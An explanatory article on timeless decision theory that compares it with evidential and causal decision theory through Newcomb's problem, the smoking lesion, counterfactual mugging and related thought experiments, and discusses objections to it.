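# Timeless decision theory and the problem of updating on observations

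## Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the two theories they divide

Decision theory is the study of which available act an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of the abstract computation that it runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the theory in full in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), written for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

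Timeless decision theory (TDT) came out of a dispute, then four decades old, about cases in which someone has predicted the agent's choice or the choice is a symptom of something the agent cannot change. TDT gives intuitive answers to the best-known cases but has trouble with a newer one, counterfactual mugging. In that case, an agent that updates on its observations before choosing refuses to pay a sum that it would earlier have wanted itself to pay.

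### The two problems

The dispute began with Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. He discussed it again in 1974 and 1993, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008).

A highly reliable predictor, here called Omega, sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Omega has already predicted the choice, and put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box. Omega has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box.

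The smoking lesion takes place in an imaginary world where smoking and lung cancer go together although smoking does not cause cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper on a successor to TDT, give it these numbers. A lesion of an artery makes people love smoking, and it also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Among people without the lesion the rate is 1%. An agent who cannot find out whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. (In his 2010 paper Yudkowsky used chewing gum instead, because in real life smoking does cause cancer.)

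The two problems deliberately use the same payoffs. In each, something the agent cannot now influence determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure thousand. Many people would still like to take one box in the first problem and smoke in the second, but it is hard to find a single rule that recommends both.

### Expected utility, and the difference between seeing and doing

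Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent values chocolate ice cream at 10, vanilla at 5 and no ice cream at 0. She would give up a 90% chance of vanilla (expected utility 4.5) for a 50% chance of chocolate (expected utility 5). Both sides in the dispute over Newcomb's problem agree that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use as the weights.

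Yudkowsky's example, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a slippery sidewalk. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to each of its direct effects, and the arrows form no loops. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of the probabilities of each item given its direct causes. Yudkowsky suggests 25% for summer, 80% for no rain in summer, 30% for the sprinkler being on in summer, 99% for a wet sidewalk when the sprinkler is on and there is no rain, and 80% for a wet sidewalk being slippery. The probability of all five together is about 4.8%.

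A diagram of this kind can be wrong, because it implies that some facts become irrelevant once others are known. Someone who knows that it is not raining and that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about whether the sidewalk is wet from hearing that it is summer. Rain and the sprinkler "screen off" the season from the wetness. The season and the wetness are correlated only through rain and the sprinkler, so the correlation disappears when those are held fixed. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion screens off smoking from cancer, so among people who have the lesion, smokers and nonsmokers die of cancer at the same rate.

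Now some rounder numbers. Suppose that it rains on 20 mornings in 100 and that the sidewalk is wet on all 20 of them. On 20 of the other 80 mornings the sprinkler has made it wet. Before looking outside, a resident should give rain a probability of 20%, which is her prior. She looks out and sees a wet sidewalk. That leaves 40 of the 100 mornings, with rain on 20 of them, and so her probability for rain should go up to 50%. Bayes's rule is the general form of this calculation:

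p(rain | wet) = p(rain and wet) / p(wet) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50

The bar reads "given". Updating means replacing a prior by the probability conditional on what one has observed, as she has just done.

On another morning, before she has looked outside, she empties a bucket of water onto the sidewalk from an upstairs window. The sidewalk is now certainly wet, but she has learned nothing about the weather, so her probability for rain should stay at 20%. Pearl calls this an intervention. To represent it, we delete every arrow that leads *into* the wetness of the sidewalk and keep the arrows that lead out of it, since the sidewalk is as slippery as it would be after rain. In Pearl's notation, which marks an intervention with "do", p(rain | wet) is 50%, while p(rain | do(wet)) is 20%.

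### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ in this one respect. Write a for an act, o for an outcome and u(o) for its utility, and sum over all the outcomes:

EDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(o) p(o | a)

CDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(o) p(o | do(a))

An EDT agent treats her own act like any other observation and asks how good it would be to learn that she had done it, whereas a CDT agent treats the act as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* similarly explains that the probabilities of outcomes depend on the act, and that CDT takes this dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential.

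Take dollars as utilities and let Omega be right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. For an EDT agent the sums, which Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) also works through, are:

- Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box, because its expected payoff is far higher, and she would do the same with a far worse predictor. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Martin Gardner's 1974 column in *Scientific American*, printed Nozick's report on readers' letters about the puzzle. Many of the one-boxers who wrote in had worked out that a predictor who is right with probability 0.5005 is good enough.

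The CDT agent begins with the probability that box B is full. Call it q. Her act cannot cause the box to be full or empty, so q is the same whatever she does:

- Box B alone: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q. Omega's 99% record affects only her estimate of q. If she is sure that she will take both boxes, she should put q at 0.01 and expect $11,000, the same figure the EDT agent calculates for two-boxing. She thinks that the million is almost certainly missing already, and that giving up the $1,000 would not put it there.

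Behind the algebra is an older and simpler argument. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Taking both boxes pays more in both columns. Yudkowsky imagines that box B has no back and that a friend of the agent can see inside. Whatever the friend sees, she can work out that the agent would be $1,000 richer taking both boxes.

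The argument depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A second table in Gardner's column divides them into "Omega predicts correctly" and "Omega predicts incorrectly". In that table, two-boxing yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 or $0, and neither act dominates. A two-boxer therefore needs a reason to prefer the first table. Under CDT, the reason is that the agent's act has no effect on what is in the box but, because the prediction has already been made, does determine whether it was correct.

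In the smoking lesion the EDT agent looks worse. Smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so she abstains, although abstaining does nothing for her health. The CDT agent smokes because she sees that smoking doesn't affect her chance of cancer. Under some refined versions of EDT the agent smokes too, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent also takes both boxes from Omega.

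One-boxers often ask why, if two-boxing is so rational, one-boxers have all the money. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that a good predictor who richly rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. Yudkowsky thinks this answer works only if the predictor cares *how* people decide, for instance by paying only those who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Omega pays everyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky's point seems right, and it distinguishes Newcomb's problem from an arbitrary bribe, but it will not persuade a two-boxer who holds that the chance to earn the million ended when Omega made its prediction.

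### Nozick's challenge

Nozick considered a compromise, which was to use dominance when the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise to maximise expected utility with conditional probabilities. Following this rule means taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He rejected it because of cases like the following, which he retells in Gardner's column.

In an example of Nozick's that has the same structure as the smoking lesion, a man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene that causes it also makes people tend towards the scholarly life. T did not have the gene. The man would somewhat prefer to be an academic, but he reasons that choosing graduate school would make it likely that S is his father, so he becomes a baseball player. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The states are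 not probabilistically independent of the acts, because the choice of career is evidence about who the father is, but dominance still seems to be the right guide. Nozick concluded that what matters is whether the act *influences* the state.

In 1969 Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, issued a challenge that Yudkowsky quotes at length. He asked one-boxers to name the difference that justifies ignoring dominance in Newcomb's problem but obeying it in the cases of inherited disease. Even if they could not, he cautioned, one cannot settle a hard case simply by pointing to an easy one that resembles it, because whatever makes the first case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Whoever offers the parallel has to explain why one case is so much clearer than the other.

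Gibbard and Harper held that the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky thinks they differ once the agent can commit herself in advance. If a CDT agent can bind herself to taking one box before Omega makes its prediction, she will gladly do so, because binding herself causes Omega to fill the box. She will decline a chance to bind herself never to smoke, since that would cause nothing she wants. The two problems therefore differ by the CDT agent's own standards. This doesn't show that she should take one box when she has made no commitment and the boxes are in front of her, but it does show that a CDT agent who expects to meet Omega and can change how she makes decisions will do so. Yudkowsky calls a theory "reflectively consistent" if its followers would not choose to replace it with another, and CDT does not meet this condition.

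Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion to Omega's accurate model of how the agent decides, which a lesion lacks. TDT represents this in the causal diagram by adding a node for the unknown output of the computation that the agent and Omega's model share.

### Acts and policies

EDT and CDT, as described so far, are both rules for choosing an act. The agent updates on what she has seen and compares the acts open to her. She could instead choose a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. Suppose the resident with the wet sidewalk can see that it is wet or dry, and can wear boots or shoes. She then has four policies: boots always, shoes always, boots only when it is wet, and boots only when it is dry. Before looking outside, she works out the expected utility of each policy from her prior and picks the best.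 Then she looks out and does what the policy assigns. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the procedure formally: the agent computes the expected utility of every mapping f from inputs to outputs, finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility, and on receiving the input X returns f*(X).

In ordinary life, choosing a policy in advance leads to the same acts as updating on each observation and then choosing. The expected utility of the resident's policy is a sum with one term for wet mornings and one for dry mornings, each weighted by its probability. What she wears on wet mornings affects only the first term, so the best policy assigns to each observation the act she would choose after updating on it. The two methods can lead to different acts only if what happens to her after one observation depends on what she *would have done* after a different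 one, as it can when a predictor is involved.

### From March 2009 to the paper of 2010

Vladimir Nesov described such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is now asking her for the $100.

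Yudkowsky had worked out TDT by then but had not published it. On 20 July he wrote on the same forum that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer to Omega's request, but that he had no general theory that gave this answer. He could argue informally that the agent should decide as if she did not yet know how the coin had landed, but he had no algorithm for doing so.

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had little hope that TDT would be published soon and proposed an alternative. GreaterWrong, another front end for the forum, dates his post to 13 August. His procedure has no explicit updating step, and he first tried it on counterfactual mugging, which had been under discussion since March 2009. The procedure later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky answered within a week with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a quick summary of the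 ideas behind TDT, and his full paper followed in 2010.

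## How timeless decision theory models a choice and takes one box

Omega's prediction and the agent's choice match, although neither causes the other. In an ordinary causal diagram they would need a common cause, and the obvious candidate is the state of the agent's brain when Omega examined it. Yudkowsky argues in his 2010 paper that a physical common cause is not enough. He first makes this argument about calculators.

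### Two calculators

Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, will each compute 678 × 987 and display the result at 5pm on Tuesday, so no signal can pass between them in time. Before then, you inspect both transistor by transistor and satisfy yourself that they work and will multiply those two numbers. You don't do the multiplication yourself, but someone you trust tells you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and you give each a probability of 50%.

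If you knew the complete physical state of a die about to roll, learning about anything else could not improve your forecast. But you know the complete physical state of both calculators and still can't say what either will display, even though you are sure they will display the same thing.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with bets. You would gladly pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669186, and another $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the one on Neptune shows 669168. You would not pay 10 cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen, because they can't both happen. You would happily pay $2 for a ticket that wins $2.10 if at least one happens, because one of them must. But if you bet by a diagram in which the only causes of the displays are the physical states of the calculators, you would treat the displays as independent given those states. You would put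 the chance of both events at 25% and the chance of at least one at 75%. You would then value the $100 ticket at $25 and the $2.10 ticket at only about $1.58, so you would turn down a guaranteed profit of ten cents.

To get the bets right, Yudkowsky adds a node for the unknown output of the computation 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. Another node, for the factory that made both calculators, explains why they are physically alike. It cannot replace the computation node, because you have already inspected everything the factory contributed.

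Yudkowsky claims that our *uncertainty* about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a cause, not that numbers physically act on transistors. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the example of three slightly unreliable calculators working out 123 × 456. If two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, we treat the displays as evidence about a single hidden value, just as we would treat the readings of three thermometers.

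Some statisticians would protest that 678 × 987 is a fixed number, and that fixed numbers don't have probabilities. Yudkowsky replies with a choice of gambles. In the first, someone shoots you if the answer is 669186. In the second, someone shoots you unless a fair coin lands heads four times running. A sensible person who can't do the multiplication takes the first gamble, and by choosing it she treats the answer as something with a probability. (The answer is in fact 669186, so she dies. It was still the better gamble.)

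The node stands for a computation, which is an algorithm applied to a specific input. For example, applying the algorithm "multiply by 987" to 678 gives the computation 678 × 987. The whole theory depends on the assumption that a computation has the same output wherever anyone runs it.

### Andy at 7am and at 8am

Andy is a human mind running on a computer, or some other agent whose mind others can copy exactly. He arrives for Newcomb's problem at 7am. The experimenters copy him and his surroundings, run the copy, and play it a recording in which they announce that they have already filled box B or left it empty. They then fill box B if and only if the copy takes box B alone. At 8am the original Andy hears the same recording and chooses. The announcement is true by then, although it was false when the copy heard it, and the copy could not have detected this from its surroundings.

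This version keeps the condition that two-boxers rely on, since the box is already full or empty at 8am and nothing Andy does will alter it. But it removes the mystery about how Omega predicts Andy's choice correctly. Barring a hardware fault, Omega cannot be wrong about Andy, just as the calculator on Neptune cannot disagree with the one in Mongolia.

The diagram has the same shape as the one for the calculators:

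- From Andy's state at 7am, arrows lead to the simulated choice and to the choice at 8am.
- From the computation node, which stands for the unknown output of Andy's decision computation, arrows lead to the same two choices.
- From the simulated choice, an arrow leads to the contents of box B.
- From the contents of box B and from the choice at 8am, arrows lead to the payoff.

Without the computation node, anyone who had fully examined Andy at 7am would have to treat the two choices as independent, which is the same mistake as paying for the $100 ticket. Anyone who includes the node and assigns a 60% probability to Andy taking only box B also assigns 60% to box B being full, whether that person is Andy or a spectator.

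A two-boxer could accept everything so far. The diagram yields only probabilities, and Yudkowsky stresses that using it does not commit anyone to TDT.

### From the diagram to a decision

A TDT agent considers each output that her computation might return, works out how good the world would be if the computation returned it, and returns the best one. The 2010 paper describes this in words. The formula comes from *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Let C be the output of the very computation that the agent is running as she decides. In the notation used above for the other two theories:

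EDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(o) p(o | a)

CDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(o) p(o | do(a))

TDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(o) p(o | do(C = a))

In Yudkowsky's original version, the probabilities are also conditional on the "rest of universe", meaning whatever else the agent takes as given. What the agent includes in it will matter a good deal in counterfactual mugging.

CDT and TDT both use Pearl's interventions, but they intervene on different nodes. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a post on the same forum, points out that a CDT agent sets her physical act. In Andy's diagram the act has an arrow only to the payoff, so setting it doesn't change the contents of box B. A TDT agent sets C, and both the simulated choice and the contents of box B are downstream of C.

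A computation that reasons about its own output is in a sense circular. If an agent tried to find C's output by running C, that run would have to run C again, and so on without end. The TDT agent avoids this by supposing an output and following the arrows down from it.

Newcomb's problem by itself doesn't show that we need the abstract computation node. Anna Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009) compares CDT and TDT with a third kind of agent, who sets the node for her own "innards", the physical circuitry between her senses and her acts. This agent also takes one box, because what Omega finds when it scans her circuitry is an effect of that circuitry. Salamon separates this agent from TDT with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the other player runs the same algorithm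 but has never scanned the agent, her circuitry has no physical effect on him, so an agent who reasons from her circuitry defects. A TDT agent who is confident enough that they share an algorithm cooperates, because the output she is choosing is also his.

TDT leaves a choice connected to its causes, even though it is described in terms of setting nodes. When a writer on LessWrong later described TDT as cutting the choice off from its causes, Yudkowsky objected that it severs nothing, because nothing in real life is uncaused. The agent conditions on the starting state of her program. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* explains that influences such as education and upbringing affect a decision by making the agent the person she is. Once she knows her starting state, she learns nothing more about what she will choose by considering her upbringing, just as you learn nothing more about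 two calculators you have taken apart by considering the factory that made them. She still doesn't know what the computation returns from that state, but this is a logical fact that no upbringing could have made different. She can therefore suppose one output or another without revising her beliefs about her past.

In Andy's diagram, no arrow leads into the computation node, so there is nothing to sever. Learning the value of C therefore has the same effect there as setting it. The condition on the starting state is more of a problem. A program could perhaps inspect its own code, but a person making a decision knows little about the state she started from, so her choice may tell her something about her past.

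### The million

If the simulation is perfect and C is "box B alone", the simulated Andy takes only box B, the experimenters fill it, and the real Andy gets $1,000,000. If C is instead "both boxes", box B is empty and he gets $1,000. The computation therefore returns "box B alone", both in the simulation and at 8am. The dominance argument depends on the payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0, which occur only if the two Andys choose differently, and in this diagram they never do.

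Omega doesn't have to be so thorough. The young Gauss, told to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, saw that the answer was 5050 without doing the additions, and Omega might predict a choice in the same way. Or it might simulate a million Andys in rooms with walls of every colour except green, find that 999 in 1,000 take only box B, and predict with 99.9% confidence that the real Andy, whose walls are green, will too. The colour doesn't matter as long as Andy doesn't know which colour marks the real room.

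For a predictor who is very good but fallible, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches an error rate. At 99% accuracy, returning "box B alone" leads to a full box with probability 0.99, so its expected value is $990,000. Returning "both boxes" has an expected value of $11,000. The EDT agent gets the same figures by treating her act as evidence, while the TDT agent gets them by setting C.

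He also has a second way of drawing it, in which the agent is unsure what Omega is running. Let r be the probability that Omega runs something whose output is bound to match hers. Otherwise it pays her no attention, and fills the box with some probability s:

- Box B alone: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × s × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − r) × s × $1,000,000

Taking one box is better whenever r is above 0.001, for any value of s. If s is 0.5, a predictor with 99% accuracy has an r of 0.98, and the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The choice between the two diagrams therefore hardly matters in Newcomb's problem.

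### Worlds that cannot exist

Yudkowsky's main complaint about CDT is that its followers imagine themselves to be a special case. He describes Bob, a CDT agent who watches a thousand games and sees Omega get every one of them right. When the next player takes only box B, Bob easily predicts that it contains a million dollars. On his own turn, however, he switches to a different causal diagram, in which his act has no causes and the box is empty whatever he does.

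Worse, if Omega predicts by simulating Bob, Bob is imagining something contradictory. He expects the simulated Bob to have taken both boxes, and he asks what would happen if the real Bob took one. Since both run the same computation, he is imagining one computation with two different outputs, as if 678 × 987 equaled 669186 in one place and 669168 in another. Before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false, but Bob can't do the same here because the contradiction is obvious.

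This argument seems to work equally well against TDT, and Yudkowsky concedes much of the point. Andy's computation is deterministic and has only one possible output, so every alternative he considers except the one he ends up choosing is an impossible world too. Yudkowsky says the difference is that Bob can see that his world is impossible, whereas a TDT agent does not yet know which of hers are. Even if she has a good guess, it is enough that more thinking might change her mind.

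A version of Newcomb's problem in Gardner's column raises the question of how anyone can settle an output that is already fixed. Box B is transparent and holds a slip of paper with a large number on it. The player wins the million if the number is prime, and Omega chose a prime if and only if it predicted that she would take box B alone. Gardner remarks that no act of will can make a composite number prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change her own decision either, if changing it means that it is first one thing and then another. He would like decision theorists to speak of *determining* outcomes instead of *changing* them. The agent determines what she will do by deliberating, even if a sufficiently good physicist could have worked it out beforehand.

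Yudkowsky himself suggests a way for two-boxers to avoid the charge of inconsistency. They can imagine that a force unknown to Omega presses the button for box B alone, and Andy gets nothing. This world contains no contradiction, because the computation had the same output both times and something else pressed the button. If this is what Bob means when he asks what would happen if he took one box, he is imagining something possible. The contradiction appears only if he is asking about the output of his computation, and the two sides disagree about whether he should be.

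Another of Yudkowsky's arguments uses a bet. Suppose that box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and that a CDT agent who has not made up her mind gives it a 63% chance of being full now. A third button takes both boxes and bets $100, at 5-for-1, that box B is full. She calculates that the bet earns $215 on average, but Omega leaves the box empty for people who press that button, so she loses her $100. This is a real problem for a careless CDT agent, but a careful one already expects an empty box, so she declines the bet and still takes both boxes. Yudkowsky admits that experience can't be used to decide between the theories, because they disagree about the consequences of acts the agent doesn't perform.

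### What the paper leaves undone

The paper gives no formal algorithm. Yudkowsky says he is delaying it because he wants to add steps related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability (roughly, that a choice should still look best once you suppose you have made it), but the paper ends without them. It also gives no method for assigning probabilities to the outputs of unfinished computations, though he says "ask a human mathematician" will do for now.

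Yudkowsky calls his treatment of imperfect predictors "somewhat ad-hoc" and attributes this to the diagrams. They are good at representing chains of causes, in which each link adds its own uncertainty, but in a chain of proofs, where A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, knowing A already settles D. An agent who wonders how far Omega's shortcut agrees with her own reasoning is uncertain about both causes and logical implications, and Yudkowsky has no efficient way of combining the two kinds of uncertainty. He says that his arrow with an error rate will have to be removed if it ever leads someone to take a plainly contradictory world seriously.

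*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges "visible incompletenesses" in how to draw the diagram when some computations depend on others, or involve reasoning about others without running them. These gaps matter little in Newcomb's problem, where every reasonable diagram gives the same answer, but they mean that an agent can apply TDT only if it already has the diagram.

### When two processes run the same computation

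The verdict depends on where the arrows from C lead, which in turn depends on which physical systems count as running the same program. There is no single natural way to divide an object into program and data. At one extreme, every object runs the same program, the laws of physics, and its particles are the data. At the other, each complete physical state is its own program, with no data. Many divisions lie in between. Suppose Andy is in a green room and his copy is in a blue one. Under the first description, they run the same program, but so does every other object, including the furniture. Under the second, they run different programs because their physical states differ, so no arrow leads from C to the prediction and the TDT agent takes both boxes.

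Yudkowsky lets two computations share a node if one can prove that their outputs always match, however different their code looks. Omega can therefore leave out the wall colour if the colour provably makes no difference. A commenter on Salamon's post doubts that this helps much, because one may never find out whether two programs give the same results for the same inputs, and the question is then effectively meaningless. The commenter would rather compare the processes in two heads directly, as one compares two similar plants without supposing an ideal plant behind them. But in TDT a computation has its input built in, so the agent needs to know only whether the outputs match in the problem she faces, not whether they match for every input.

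The same discussion also raises the problem of hardware faults. A cosmic ray might flip a bit, and the agent would then not be running the computation she thinks she is. One commenter suggests letting the machine's physical state select which computation it runs. That seems right, and it fits Yudkowsky's general view that physical causes can affect what an agent computes but not what a given computation returns.

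The calculator example suggests a test that doesn't require a theory of programs. If someone who had examined both starting states completely would still change their expectation of one output after learning the other, the diagram needs some link between them. Sameness then becomes a matter of degree and depends on the agent's own uncertainty, as Yudkowsky wanted. But the test detects only correlation, so it can't determine which way the arrow should run. If the arrow ran from Omega's prediction to the agent's computation, setting C would not change the prediction, and the agent would take both boxes. Yudkowsky draws it the other way because a change in Andy's computation would lead Omega to change its model, whereas a change in the model would not affect Andy. This is a good reason when one party has studied the other, but it doesn't help with two strangers who happen to think alike.

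Perhaps TDT doesn't have to answer every case. In the comments on *What Program Are You?*, a LessWrong post of October 2009, one writer warns against "Complete Theory Bias", a desire to settle every open question that stops people from working on partial solutions. This is a reasonable defence of TDT for exact copies like Andy's, but a weaker one for the original Omega, whose methods nobody knows.

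In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the supposition itself. He is criticizing functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, whose followers also suppose that a mathematical function returns something it does not. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood, as in the proof that there is no largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty, but it would also contain a million and a round square. Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing the impossible. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is at least possible.

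TDT can partly answer this objection, because its agent does not deduce everything that follows from her supposition. She sets the value of a node and follows the arrows from it, and no arrow leads from C to a round square. But someone has to draw the arrows, and logic does not determine which mathematical facts lie downstream of which. Schwarz's own suggestion avoids this problem, but it resembles Salamon's reasoning from one's circuitry and would presumably miss the distant twin in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason.

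He also gives a case in which an agent is worse off because the supposition covers someone else's choice as well as his own. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant probability that he would not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. So under FDT he should have children, and he ends up with a much worse life than a CDT agent would. A TDT agent in his place has to ask whether his father ran the same computation. Father and son surely differed in their memories and much else. He can stay childless only if those differences matter, unlike the colour of Andy's walls, and Yudkowsky's paper gives no general way to tell whether they do.

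## How the theory handles the smoking lesion

In Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent makes the same choice as an EDT agent. To improve on EDT, it must smoke in the smoking lesion, where an EDT agent abstains. Yudkowsky works through a version with chewing gum, which he calls Solomon's problem after an example of Gibbard and Harper's. Their King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that rulers who do this often face revolts, but the act doesn't cause the revolts. Uncharismatic rulers tend to do such things, and their sneaky bearing makes people rebel.

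### The gum and the gene

In Yudkowsky's version, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. A second study finds that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and it gives separate death rates for people with and without the gene:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

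Chewing gum lowers the death rate both among people with the gene and among people without it. Chewers still die more often overall, because the gene makes people prone to abscesses and also makes them chew. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The rates in the first study don't fit the table. Whatever proportion of chewers carry the gene, their death rate can't be above 89%, and the rate for abstainers can't be below 11%. The argument doesn't depend on this, but a worked example needs consistent numbers. Suppose that 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers carry the gene. An EDT agent who doesn't know whether she has it compares her chances of dying given each act:

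- Chew: 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8% ≈ 85%
- Abstain: 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11% ≈ 15%

So she abstains. If half the population chews, half of it carries the gene, and a CDT agent who knows nothing more about herself starts with a probability of 50%. She keeps it at 50% whichever act she is considering:

- Chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%
- Abstain: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

So she chews. The 50% doesn't affect her choice, because if she gives the gene a probability of g, chewing lowers her risk by 3 + 7g percentage points, which is always positive.

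### Louie's diagram

Yudkowsky asks how such a correlation could survive once people knew about it. In a population of CDT agents, everyone would chew as soon as the second study came out, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. If only some people had read the study, the correlation would disappear among its readers.

To preserve the correlation, he imagines a world in which most people are naive EDT agents who have avoided gum since the first table of clinical outcomes appeared. Carriers of CGTA have a mutation that makes them reason differently, and they chew gum. Louie is a carrier, though he may not know it.

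The diagram for this world has two computation nodes. E stands for the output of the evidential computation that people without the gene run, and X for the output of the computation that carriers run. The arrows are as follows:

- From the gene, arrows lead to throat abscesses and to Louie's choice.
- From E and from X, arrows lead to Louie's choice.
- From Louie's choice, an arrow leads to throat abscesses, because gum protects against them.

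(The table requires the last arrow. Yudkowsky writes at one point that chewing and abscesses are independent given the gene, but his own figures contradict this.)

Louie's choice depends only on X if he has the gene and only on E if he lacks it. But no arrow leads from the gene to either computation node, because a gene can affect which computation a brain runs but not what that computation returns. Similarly, the factory that made a calculator can't affect the product of 678 and 987.

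Yudkowsky draws this diagram before he introduces his decision procedure and gives the verdict only informally, but we can derive it from the diagram. Louie supposes that the computation he is running returns "abstain" and follows the arrows from it. They lead to his choice and then to his throat. None leads back to the gene, so its probability doesn't change. The same is true when he supposes "chew". He therefore compares the same figures as the CDT agent. If he gives the gene a probability of 50%, his chance of dying is 48.5% if he chews and 55% if he abstains, so he chews.

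According to Yudkowsky, the diagram also shows what is wrong with abstaining. Someone who may have the gene thinks that if she abstained, she would probably turn out not to have it. Since all carriers run X, she is imagining that X returns "abstain" in her case and "chew" in everyone else's. Yudkowsky found the same contradiction in Bob's reasoning about Newcomb's problem. If X returned "abstain", the whole population would abstain, and abstaining would not be evidence about anyone's genes.

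This charge seems too strong. Someone who doesn't know whether she is running E or X can, without contradiction, take her own abstaining as a sign that she is running E. If Louie knows that he is running X, he already knows that he has the gene, so even an evidential calculation compares 89% with 99% and favors chewing. TDT and EDT therefore recommend different choices to Louie only while he is unsure which computation he is running. *Learning* that his computation returned "abstain" would then suggest that it was E, whereas *setting* its output to "abstain" gives him no evidence about which one it was.

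### An answer to Nozick

Nozick asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differs from Solomon's problem. According to TDT, the contents of box B depend on the agent's computation, but the gene does not. On this view, a dominance argument may hold the gene fixed but not the contents of the box.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent facing the smoking lesion considers smoking with some probability p of cancer and abstaining with the same p. In Newcomb's problem, she considers possibilities in which the probability that box B is full changes with her choice. A two-boxer can agree that the problems differ in this way and still deny that the difference matters.

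In 1993 Nozick proposed another explanation of why people take one box and yet smoke. He suggested that they weigh both evidential and causal expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, about a million dollars is at stake evidentially and only a thousand causally, so the evidential utility outweighs the causal and people take one box.

Yudkowsky devised a case called Newcomb's Soda to test this. Subjects in a trial are randomly assigned one of two sodas, half to each. One soda gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other gives them one for vanilla. They then choose one of the two ice creams. The experimenters pay $1,000,000 to everyone who drank the chocolate soda and $1,000 to everyone who eats vanilla ice cream. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla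 soda.

An EDT agent expects $900,000 from eating chocolate and $101,000 from eating vanilla, so Nozick's proposal should favor EDT's choice here too. A TDT agent eats vanilla, because which soda she drank doesn't depend on her computation. Yudkowsky posed this problem and Newcomb's problem to four friends who had not heard of the latter. Three took one box and the fourth took both. All four chose vanilla, though one first said chocolate. The sample is small, but the three one-boxers gave the combination of answers that Nozick's proposal has trouble explaining.

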